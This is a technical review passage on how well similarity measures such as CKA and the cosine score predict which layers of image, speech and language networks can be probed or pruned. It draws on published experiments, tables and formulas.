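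It is uncertain how far the theorems apply to real networks. The paper argues that large models probably use a good share of their neurons, since making them larger keeps improving their predictions, but it doesn't measure $m$ for any of them. It also leaves open whether training tends to reach the exceptional settings. For transformers, it concludes that weak alignment should spread through the residual stream, whereas matches between individual units should appear only inside the attention and feed-forward steps.

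These predictions concern corresponding layers of two networks, such as layer 6 in each. They give no reason to expect layers 6 and 9 of the same network to be alike, because those layers are at different stages of its computation. A probing task such as part-of-speech tagging is also far easier than the task the network was trained on, so it constrains the layers much less.

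## How well CKA predicts probing and pruning results

The invented layers $A$, $B$ and $C$ prove that CKA can rank pairs of layers in the wrong order for a given task. But in several families of trained networks, CKA predicted probing and pruning results much better than this example suggests. Long runs of layers with high CKA scores coincided with plateaus in probe accuracy, and researchers could delete some of those layers with little loss in performance. Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks trained or fine-tuned on one classification task and then tested on the same task.

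### Repeated layers and block structure in image networks

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues deepened a small convolutional network by repeating its layers two, four or eight times, and trained each version on CIFAR-10. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but further repetition made it worse. In the version with eight copies, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's.

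To check whether those layers were still refining anything, they trained a logistic regression probe on every layer. Probe accuracy rose steadily with depth in the shallower versions but levelled off less than halfway through the deepest one, as expected from the CKA map.

This is an extreme case, since the network was so deep that it did worse than its shallower versions. The result also concerns only what a probe can decode. Because the network had no shortcut connections, deleting a late layer would give the next layer activations that its weights do not fit. This could harm the network's performance even if the deleted layer made the classes no easier to decode.

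In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) went on to delete layers. They studied ResNets, image networks that add the output of each small group of layers to a running sum, much as transformers do. Of their networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, some had 164 layers or more, and others were up to ten times the usual width. They trained each design from ten random starting points and used an unbiased version of CKA, so small-sample bias doesn't explain their results.

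In the wide and deep networks, many consecutive layers had very similar representations, which appear as a bright square on the CKA map. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern block structure. The pattern depends on the network's size relative to its training data. When they trained on fewer images, narrower networks developed blocks too.

Probe accuracy rose throughout networks without block structure but hardly improved inside a block. Groups of layers were then deleted one at a time, working backwards from the end of each of the network's three stages and leaving the shortcut connections in place. Deletions from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with block structure, but hurt it in networks without. The size of the loss also seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was. ReLU neurons inside a block switched between zero and positive outputs about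 as much as neurons elsewhere, so each layer still computed a nonlinear function of its input.

### Fine-tuned language and speech models

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, looked for the same pattern in three language models related to BERT: RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA. They fine-tuned each model separately on twelve tasks, for up to 10,000 steps per task. Eight tasks came from GLUE, and the others included classifying Yelp reviews and answering multiple-choice questions. They computed CKA on the summary token that the classifier takes as input, using each task's validation examples.

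In almost every RoBERTa and ALBERT model, the layers formed an earlier and a later cluster, with high similarity within each and low similarity between them. For ALBERT fine-tuned on RTE, the first cluster covered roughly the first 10 layers and the second the last 14. RTE has few enough validation examples to inflate ordinary CKA, but that bias would raise scores both within and between clusters.

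If the later layers contribute little, the classifier should still work when it receives the output of an earlier layer. Phang and colleagues tested this without further training. In the RoBERTa model for Yelp reviews, discarding the top 4 of 12 layers reduced accuracy only from 96.1% to 95.5%. The top few layers were also dispensable for many of the other tasks, and ALBERT could lose a larger fraction of its layers than RoBERTa.

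Applying a classifier trained on the last layer to an earlier layer is a harder test than training a new probe, because the earlier layer has to encode the answer along the same directions as the last. CKA ignores rotations, so a high score doesn't guarantee that these directions match, but the residual stream probably makes it more likely.

By contrast, most fine-tuned versions of ELECTRA had no clear clusters, and its later layers were generally dissimilar. Discarding almost any number of top layers ruined performance, and even with a retrained classifier, accuracy fell quickly after one or two were removed. CKA therefore distinguished the two models with dispensable top layers from ELECTRA, though three models is a small sample. Phang and colleagues speculated that ELECTRA differs because of its pretraining task, detecting replaced words.

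CKA agreed less well with the results in the lower layers. Skipping a single layer of RoBERTa often made little difference, but skipping the first layer badly hurt performance on several tasks. Skipping more than two consecutive middle layers sharply reduced it on MNLI and RTE, while sentiment classification held up with slightly longer gaps.

ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, so all 24 of its layers compute the same function, yet their representations form two distinct clusters in the CKA maps. Low CKA between two layers is therefore not evidence that they compute different functions.

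*How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar two-part structure in speech models. It studied the base (12 transformer layers) and large (24 layers) versions of wav2vec2 and wavLM, fine-tuned to recognise 35 spoken words with accuracies between 97.2% and 98.9%. CKA divided the layers into a first block, covering two-thirds to three-quarters of the stack, and a second block of the last four or five layers. A score based on shared nearest neighbours gave the same two blocks.

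Dorszewski and colleagues could delete 25% to 42% of the layers without retraining and keep 95% of the original accuracy. That threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows the base wav2vec2 model's error rate to rise from 1.7% to 6.6%. They chose which layers to delete using the cosine score or a version of it that uses nearest neighbours, not CKA, so the experiment supports the blocks as a rough guide but doesn't test CKA as a pruning rule.

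Deleting either whole block made performance collapse, and in the large wavLM model, deleting half of the first block was enough. High similarity within a block may mean that some of its layers can be removed, but it doesn't mean that all of them can.

They also replaced the transformer stack with one or two newly trained layers. Most of these networks kept more than 95% of the original performance, with up to 98% fewer parameters. A linear classifier with no transformer layers reached 79%. They conclude that the stack is almost completely redundant for downstream applications, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one easy task. The experiment shows that a newly trained replacement can recognise 35 words with little computation, but the original network still fails if either of its blocks is removed.

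The early evidence is more limited for language models that have not been fine-tuned on one task. *CRaSh* (2023) grouped the layers of OPT-1.3B, a 2022 model from Meta, by the similarity of their representations. Removing layers from within a group changed the predictions read from the intermediate layers less than removing layers at regular intervals did. The comparison was qualitative and covered a few tokens, and it doesn't show how much performance the model lost.

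### Why a single task makes agreement likelier

Linear CKA weights patterns by their variance, so its results should agree with a probe's when the probe's task accounts for much of a layer's variance. This tends to happen in the later layers of a network trained on one classification task, because those layers have to separate the classes and need little other information.

The four-input example shows how much this matters. Suppose that training makes the task pattern $t$ three times as large as the unrelated patterns $a$ and $b$, instead of the reverse, so that the three layers become

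$$A'=[3t,\,a],\qquad B'=[3t,\,b],\qquad C'=[a].$$

Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A',B')=\frac{1296}{1312}\approx 0.99,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(A',C')=\frac{4}{\sqrt{1312}}\approx 0.11.$$

CKA now gives a high score to the two layers that share the answer (up from 0.012) and a low score to the layer that lacks it (down from 0.994), although what a linear probe can decode from each layer hasn't changed.

Some evidence suggests that trained classifiers resemble this second case. Kornblith and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting points and counted the dimensions in which both networks arranged the images similarly. The 64-neuron layer just before the output had about 10 such dimensions, which is also the number of classes. In the models that Phang and colleagues fine-tuned, the later layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT were unlike any layer of the original pretrained model, but ALBERT's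 later layers were similar between two fine-tuning runs on RTE. Both results suggest that the task had come to dominate those layers.

One can check this condition by measuring how much of a layer's variance comes from differences between class averages. If the share is small, the favourable results above are a poor guide. A small share is likely when someone probes a general language model for grammar, and it may explain why CKA and Dalvi and colleagues' probes disagreed about BERT's first two layers.

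### Block structure from a few dominant inputs

A network can also develop blocks for a reason largely unrelated to the task. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) traced block structure to the first principal component of the layers involved. This component accounted for most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer, and removing it almost eliminated the block. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) then looked for the images responsible.

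Most images had small values on this component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in a second network of the same design, trained from a different starting point. In the first network, plain blue images produced even larger activations than the photographs did, while plain white ones produced much smaller ones.

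When Nguyen and colleagues left the most dominant 10% of images out of the CKA calculation, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

This change did not alter the network or the function any layer computes. Someone whose sample had few blue backgrounds would have seen no block and had no reason to call those layers redundant. Davari and colleagues had to retrain their networks to produce chosen shapes in CKA maps, but these blocks arose from ordinary training.

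Nguyen and colleagues also prevented the block from forming by penalising any layer whose first principal component explained more than 20% of its variance. Accuracy didn't fall, and it improved slightly on CIFAR-100 and with small training sets, though they warn that the penalty may have had other effects on the network.

It is not obvious how to reconcile this with the successful pruning in the 2020 paper. Block structure and dispensable layers likely have a common cause, since a network that is too large for its training data has more layers than it needs and also tends to develop a dominant component. Block structure would then be a sign of excess capacity but not a reliable way to identify which layers are dispensable. Deleting layers from a network trained with the penalty would help to settle this. If the middle stage is still dispensable without block structure, then something else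 must explain why it can be removed.

The experiments on dominant inputs used large image networks and small datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues say that language models need separate study. Extreme activations have since been found in language models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which makes a similar effect plausible in those models.

### Testing similarity scores against probe accuracy

The studies above mostly compare a map with a graph by eye. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) quantifies this comparison in four steps.

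1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some chosen way, such as random seed, layer, or the number of principal components kept.
2. Measure how well each one supports a task, for example with a linear probe, and take the most accurate as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference (one minus CKA, for instance) and the difference in accuracy.
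4. Rank the representations by distance and again by difference in accuracy, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The measures tested were CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. The language experiments used BERT models. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, and a score that tracks the task perfectly would have a correlation of 1.

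| What varies | Measure of performance | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe on question answering (QNLI) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Probe on sentiment (SST-2) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and components deleted | Probe on sentiment (SST-2) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
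| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

For the first two rows, Ding and colleagues used 120 representations, taken from all 12 layers of 10 BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. CKA did best on both. PWCCA did worse because it is too sensitive to the seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network.

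These high correlations support using CKA to tell early layers from late ones, but they are weak evidence about whether two neighbouring layers hold the same task information. Probe accuracy and similarity to the best layer both change a lot with depth, so a score that counted the layers between two representations might do nearly as well. The correlations were lower for image networks. Across the 14 layers of five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CKA had a correlation of 0.51 with probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.37 with probe accuracy on photographs of house numbers. Procrustes had slightly lower correlations.

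The third row reports a more direct test of whether a score reflects the loss of task information. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from each of BERT's last five layers, starting with the smallest, until only one of the 768 remained. CKA performed much worse on this test than the other two measures.

A related experiment on the last layer shows that CKA could fail badly. A change counted as detectable when the distance from the original representation exceeded the typical distance between two networks with different seeds.

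| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy on sentiment at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe started at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. By the time CKA had changed by more than the difference between seeds, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

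The formula for CKA in terms of principal components explains the result. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along component $i$, in decreasing order, and keep only the first $k$. Comparing the full representation with the reduced one gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},\qquad \text{Procrustes similarity}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}.$$

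CKA squares the variances, so the small components add almost nothing to the sum. Suppose the variance of component $i$ is proportional to $1/i$. Keeping 23 of 768 components (3%) then leaves CKA at 0.99 but reduces Procrustes similarity to 0.72.

These BERT models had not been fine-tuned on sentiment, so the information the probe used could easily lie in small components. The situation was the opposite in the experiments by Phang and colleagues, and the results differed as we would expect from the argument about variance.

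The last three rows of the table concern whole models. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts based on shared words, 100 models fine-tuned with different seeds ranged in accuracy from 0% to nearly 60%, though they performed similarly on ordinary data. All three scores detected some of this variation from ordinary inputs alone, and CKA detected the least. None of them did well when the pretraining seed also varied, and Ding and colleagues offered those tests as a challenge for future measures.

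### Benchmarks of similarity measures since 2024

The most comprehensive comparison is *ReSi*, a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), presented at a conference in 2025. It applies 24 similarity measures to 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. For two of its six tests, the researchers trained ten copies of a network from different seeds, computed the similarity of all 45 pairs at the last hidden layer, and correlated these similarities with the pairs' differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three more tests check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained in different ways, for instance on true and random labels.

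No measure was consistently best. Across all the tests combined, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which counts how many nearest neighbours an input shares between two representations, did best for vision. Rescaling representations to the same overall size also changed the results considerably. For a BERT model, Procrustes scores were much better at separating networks by how random their training labels were when the representations were not rescaled (0.86 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect).

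The sixth test is the only one that compares layers of the same network. A measure scores higher if similarity falls as the distance between layers grows, and CKA scored 0.96 out of 1 on BERT. But the test is based on the assumption that distant layers are less alike, and it doesn't measure performance on any task. On the same dataset, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in BERT's predictions and −0.06 with differences in accuracy. A measure can therefore score almost perfectly on this test and still fail to predict how much two networks differ in accuracy.

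Khandait and Gerken (2026) tried to improve on CKA in *From Layers to Networks* by combining several layers before comparing networks. They convert each layer's matrix of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk that tends to step from one input to a similar one. Multiplying the matrices for several layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. They then compute CKA, or a related score called distance correlation, on these products. The table shows how well some of these measures track differences in accuracy on the ReSi networks.

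| Measure | BERT | SmolLM2 | ResNet18 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 | 0.31 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Multi-layer CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Multi-layer distance correlation | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Multi-layer CKA was the best measure tested for the two language models, but ordinary CKA did better on ResNet18. The new score also raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.41 on the antonym challenge and from 0.12 to 0.20 on the numerical one. Khandait and Gerken say that their measures, like earlier ones, don't perform consistently well.

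Each correlation in the table comes from 45 pairs of only ten networks, so a gap of 0.1 between two measures could easily be chance. Layers spread across the network worked best for predicting accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for predicting individual outputs. Some of the advantage may come from being able to choose the layers for each test.

There is a theoretical reason not to expect one measure to be best overall. Almudévar and Ortega argue that the transformations a measure ignores implicitly determine which predictors it allows, so different measures estimate the information available to different kinds of predictor. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also treats similarity as having several dimensions, and reports that combining measures distinguishes networks better than using one alone. The benchmarks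 leave a large gap on layer redundancy, because neither ReSi nor the tests by Ding and colleagues delete a layer and compare the damage with the layer's similarity score.

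## Removing a layer and measuring the loss

Research on pruning language models provides the comparison missing from those benchmarks. Engineers delete layers, measure how much worse the model performs, and can compare that drop with each layer's similarity score. Most use the cosine score, which is simpler than CKA.

### The cosine score

Take $N$ texts, where text $i$ has $n_i$ tokens. Let $x_{ij}$ be the residual stream at token $j$ of text $i$ before a layer, and $y_{ij}$ the stream after it. The layer's cosine score is

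$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\left(1-\frac{x_{ij}\cdot y_{ij}}{\lVert x_{ij}\rVert\,\lVert y_{ij}\rVert}\right).$$

Unlike CKA, the cosine score compares each vector before and after the layer, so it is sensitive to rotation. If a layer rotated every vector by 90 degrees in the same way, its cosine score would be 1, indicating a large change, while the CKA between its input and output would also be 1, indicating no change in geometry. The cosine score is more relevant to skipping a layer because later layers have fixed weights that respond to particular directions.

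Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, explain why a low score should mark a layer as dispensable. They write the final residual stream as a sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} g_\ell(x_\ell).$$

If the updates were numerous and independent, dropping any single term would have little effect. But each layer's input contains the earlier updates, so deleting layer $\ell$ also changes the next layer's input from $x_{\ell+1}$ to $x_\ell$. When these two vectors are nearly equal, the next layer should compute nearly the same update, and the sum loses only one small term. Gromov and colleagues also expected deep layers to be easier to delete than shallow ones, because the resulting error passes through fewer layers.

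Deep layers tend to have low scores. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the way most current language models use normalisation. These models rescale the stream to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward step, then add the result to the unscaled stream. At the start of training, the stream's length therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, while the updates stay about the same length. If every update has length one and is at right angles to the stream, the cosine similarity between the next layer's input and output is about $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$ after $\ell$ layers, which is 0.95 after 10 layers and 0.98 after 30.

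Men and colleagues infer that deep layers may contribute little. But in this calculation, every layer adds an update of the same length while the residual stream gets longer, so the score falls with depth whatever the updates contain. Song and colleagues describe research that treats the same growth as a flaw that can leave the deeper layers of modern models ineffective.

The last layer is an exception. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its feed-forward step raised perplexity to 12.35, so that step accounts for most of the increase. Men and colleagues suggest that it works as part of the word-prediction stage that follows it.

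### Pruning by cosine score

To prune a model, Men and colleagues run unlabelled text from books through it, compute every layer's score and delete the lowest-scoring layers. They tested four models from 2023, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2. With about a quarter of their parameters removed and no retraining, the models kept 85% to 92% of their average score on 13 benchmarks.

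This average overstates how well the method works, because it includes tests on which the full model scored at chance, so pruning could hardly lower its score. Llama 2 7B scored 33% on a three-way choice and 50% on a two-way choice before pruning. On XSum, which requires writing a summary, pruning cut its score from 19.4 to 0.7. The larger Llama 2 lost less, falling from 23.5 to 17.6. Men and colleagues speculate that errors accumulate when a model writes many tokens, and the 2025 version of *ShortGPT* includes a separate method for generative tasks.

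Whether a deletion counts as harmless can depend entirely on the measure. In a version of Llama 2 7B with lower-precision weights, deleting nine of the 32 layers left MMLU accuracy at 43% but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8.

Gromov and colleagues delete a block of consecutive layers. They measure the angle between the residual stream before and after each possible block, at the last token of each text, and remove the block with the smallest angle. They then often fine-tune the model briefly to repair the damage, a step they call healing. Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly level as they deleted more layers, then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after deleting 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B and about 20% in the first Qwen models. After healing, prediction of web text got steadily worse with every layer deleted, without a sudden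 drop.

Healing makes these results harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can train the remaining layers to do some of what the deleted ones did. Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, without measuring angles. This rule did badly before healing but almost as well as the angle method afterwards, so the results after healing are little evidence of whether measuring similarity is useful.

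In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) deleted a quarter of the layers of Llama 3 8B (2024) at random, then healed the model by fine-tuning it on each benchmark's training data. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, reached 82%, compared with 89% when the layers were chosen by cosine score. They describe random deletion as competitive after healing, but on MMLU it reached only 35%, compared with 59% for the cosine score. Healing can therefore hide a bad choice of layers on one task but not on another.

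The cosine score's main strength is speed. One pass through the model per text scores every layer, whereas a removal test needs a separate pass for each layer. Hinostroza and colleagues took about 9 minutes on average to prune a quarter of Llama 3 8B by cosine score, and 4.6 hours to prune it by measured accuracy. The score also needs no labels, and it works fairly well when nobody knows what the smaller model will be used for. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose the layers using general web text, the cosine score gave the best average accuracy of seven methods on eight benchmarks.

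### How a small change can decide the answer

If an update is at right angles to the stream and $r$ times as long, the layer's cosine score is

$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\approx\frac{r^2}{2}.$$

An update a tenth as long as the stream therefore scores only 0.005. The score depends on the square of $r$, so halving the update's length quarters the score. An update that points along the stream scores zero, whatever its length.

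Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer with such a score can be essential. A simple case from their proof is a network with three layers and a stream of three numbers. The network answers "class 0" if the first number ends up larger than the second, and "class 1" otherwise. The third number plays no part in the answer. The correct answer is class 0.

| Step | Stream in the full network | Layer's cosine score | Stream without layer 2 |
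|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1 adds 10 to the third number | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 | (0, 1, 10) |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 | skipped |
| Layer 3 adds ten times the first number to itself and takes 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 | (0, 1, 0) |

Layer 2 has by far the lowest score, but deleting it changes the answer from right to wrong. Layer 1, with the highest score, only adds a number that layer 3 removes. Replacing 10 with a large enough number brings layer 2's score arbitrarily close to zero.

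The full theorem covers any finite set of distinct inputs with any labels. For every $\epsilon>0$ there is a transformer that labels all of them correctly, in which one layer has a cosine score of $\epsilon$ and every other layer scores higher. Deleting that one layer reduces accuracy to zero. The construction needs two conditions:

- Later layers amplify the small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect.
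- Some directions in the stream do not affect the prediction, so other layers can make large changes there and earn high scores without contributing anything.

The theorem is compatible with the bound that Hartman and colleagues proved, because the snowball effect makes the constants in that bound very large.

A proof that such a network exists doesn't show that training produces one. The second condition seems likely to hold for any single task, since most of the information in a language model's residual stream is irrelevant to, say, yes-or-no reading questions. Experiments are needed to find out how often the first condition holds.

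### Cosine scores and measured losses

Hinostroza and colleagues propose measuring a layer's relevance by the accuracy the model loses without it. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the full model, $A_{-\ell}$ its accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. The relevance of the layer is

$$R_\ell = 1-\frac{\max(A_{-\ell}-r,\,0)}{\max(A-r,\,0)}.$$

Suppose the full model scores 65% on a test with four options, where guessing gives 25%. If deleting a layer lowers the score to 45%, that layer has a relevance of 0.5, because the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. If the score falls to 25% or below, the relevance is 1. If it rises to 69%, the relevance is −0.1. The formula does not work when the full model does no better than guessing, and it is unstable just above that point. For a model that scores 30% on the same test, a change of one percentage point in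 the score after deletion shifts the relevance by 0.2.

They compared cosine scores with changes in accuracy in three models from 2023 and 2024: Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. For each of ten datasets, they deleted the middle 28 layers one at a time. The correlations were −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. A negative correlation is expected because removing a layer that changes its input more should reduce accuracy more. But the cosine score accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in the accuracy losses.

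They also report that the score put a layer at the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure makes the score look worse than it is, because a random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and the figure includes small errors such as ranking a layer ninth instead of eighth. The rate of substantial errors, 53.6% by their criterion, is more informative.

Two choices in the set-up probably lower the correlations. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers, which are plainly important and easy to identify. They also pooled the ten datasets, even though the cosine score hardly varies between datasets and the losses vary a lot. A score could rank layers reasonably well within each dataset and still correlate weakly with the losses once the data are pooled.

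Neither choice explains the result for layer 16 of OLMo. Its cosine score is very low, but deleting it cut accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets and reduced the model to chance performance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues interpret this as a snowball effect in a trained model, where later layers amplify the change. The size of the loss fits that explanation, but they did not trace how the amplification happens.

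### Two earlier conclusions tested again

*What Matters in Transformers?* (He et al., 2024) mapped cosine scores for several datasets. The maps looked much the same, and the paper concluded that a layer's importance is largely independent of the task. Hinostroza and colleagues later redrew the maps using measured accuracy. In OLMo, deleting layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematics problems and about 1% on programming instructions. In Mistral, deleting layer 23 improved accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics problems but reduced it by about 6% on the programming instructions.

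In all three models, relevance varied significantly more between datasets than the cosine score did. Some extra variation is expected because accuracy on a limited number of questions is noisy. Comparing two halves of one dataset would show how much of the variation is noise. A gap as wide as 41% against 1% is unlikely to come from sampling alone, so the claim of task independence seems to result from using a score that barely changes with the task.

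Gromov and colleagues reached the other conclusion, that shallow layers probably store much of the knowledge, while deeper layers are needed for reasoning. When they pruned Llama 2 70B by angle, MMLU scores held up at first, but scores began to fall with the first deletion on two reasoning tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). Having the model write out its reasoning on MMLU did not make its scores more sensitive to pruning, so the length of the answer was not the cause.

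Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3 8B, deleting at each step the layer whose removal caused the smallest loss on the task's own training data. Accuracy on HellaSwag was still above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, compared with 79% for the full model. GSM8K showed little loss after two deletions. Clearly, not every layer is necessary for HellaSwag, and the rapid decline on that test in the earlier study came partly from a poor choice of layers to delete. The evidence on mathematics is much weaker, since two layers out of 32 is not many, and performance on GSM8K was still more sensitive to deletions.

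Part of the difference also comes from the procedure. Gromov and colleagues deleted one consecutive block, while the new test deleted layers one by one and measured again after each deletion. When Hinostroza and colleagues used the cosine score this way, the decline on HellaSwag was already less abrupt.

### Redundancy depends on the data and the objective

If a layer's relevance differs between tasks, the data used to choose which layers to delete should affect the pruned model. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks after Hinostroza and colleagues deleted a quarter of Llama 3 8B. The full model averaged 70.0%.

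| Data used to choose the layers | Chosen by cosine score (%) | Chosen by measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own training set | 59.5 | 67.5 |
| A mix of all eight training sets | 60.1 | 65.0 |
| General web text | 59.7 | 50.2 |

The cosine score gives almost the same result whatever the data. Measured accuracy works much better when the data resemble the tests and much worse when they don't. On web text, accuracy was measured by predicting the last token of each passage, a poor stand-in for answering questions. Even data from a related benchmark can lead to poor choices of layers. Choosing layers with PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, left accuracy on MMLU at 28%, close to guessing. Choosing them with ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, gave an average accuracy of 63.2% over all eight benchmarks. No other benchmark's training set worked well for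 MMLU or BoolQ.

Kim and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B with two objectives, its perplexity on web text and its answers to commonsense questions. They did the same with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, deleting seven or nine layers. They scored the answers by the model's margin in favor of the right one. For each objective, they ran seven search methods, from ranking layers by the effect of deleting each one alone to evolutionary search over whole sets of layers.

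Optimizing for perplexity mostly removed consecutive layers in the middle and later part of the network, while optimizing for question answering spread the deletions more widely. The choice of objective had a very large effect on perplexity and a much smaller one on accuracy, as shown by these results from deleting seven layers with the simplest search method.

| Model | Objective | Average perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
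|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (full model) | 10.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 21.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commonsense questions | 166.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | None (full model) | 15.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Perplexity | 25.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Commonsense questions | 7,164.9 | 55.4 |

One pruned Llama model had eight times the perplexity of the other but answered more questions correctly. In Qwen3, choosing layers to preserve accuracy on the questions ruined the model's text prediction and didn't improve that accuracy. Across settings, changing the objective moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. Kim and colleagues therefore claim only that the objective matters more than the search method for perplexity and for which layers are chosen.

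The experiment changed the data and the objective together, so it can't separate their effects. It also used one random seed and only 64 calibration texts for each setting.

Their results also show that different sets of layers can be about equally dispensable, even when the model, data and objective are fixed, which makes it hard to list the redundant layers. Seven search methods each chose seven layers to delete from Qwen3 8B, using perplexity as the objective. Together they selected 19 different layers. No layer appeared in every set, and a typical pair of sets had only three or four layers in common. Yet six of the seven pruned models had an average perplexity between 22.9 and 25.9 (the seventh had 53.4).

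### Adding to the cosine score

Some newer methods keep the low cost of similarity scores and try to make them more reliable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, start from the observation that pruning by cosine score works on some models and fails abruptly on others. Llama 2 7B degrades gradually, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B collapse after a certain number of deletions. They suggest that the score fails partly because it ignores the size of a layer's update, so they add a second term for size:

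$$I = \alpha\,\sigma(d) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{s}{2}.$$

Here $s$ is the cosine score, $d$ measures the size of the update, and $\sigma$ maps $d$ into the range from 0 to 1. One version of $d$ is the average squared length of the update, which gives extra weight to occasional large changes. The other averages the absolute changes and is less sensitive to large ones. They search for the weight $\alpha$ that gives the pruned model the lowest perplexity on 100 short texts, so the method no longer relies on similarity alone.

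After a quarter of Llama 2 7B was removed, the squared version of SimDiff kept 91.4% of the original average score on ten benchmarks, compared with 88.5% for the cosine score. The whole advantage comes from one test, a two-way choice about what a pronoun refers to. The full model scored 37.5% on it, worse than guessing, while the model pruned with SimDiff scored 60.6%. Without this test, SimDiff kept 85.6% and the cosine score 87.7%. The evidence for SimDiff is stronger on Mistral 7B, where it had the highest average of the methods tested after a fifth of the layers were removed.

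The second term would not help with the network in the three-number example. Layer 2 makes the smallest change in direction and also adds the shortest update, so it would be the first candidate for deletion under both terms. Any score computed only from a layer's input and output has this weakness, because the importance of the change depends on what later layers do with it.

In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) compute the average cosine similarity between the inputs of every pair of layers, and sort the layers into two to four groups with similar inputs. They delete the layer in each group that is most similar to the rest of the group. They then delete more layers in the same way from whichever group's layers remain most similar. They always keep the first and last layers. They treat high similarity only as a signal for pruning,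 not as proof that two layers perform the same function.

The pattern of similarity between layers differs between model families. The average similarity between two layers was about 0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 in Qwen3 14B. In Llama, mostly nearby layers are similar, while in Qwen the similarity extends across much of the network.

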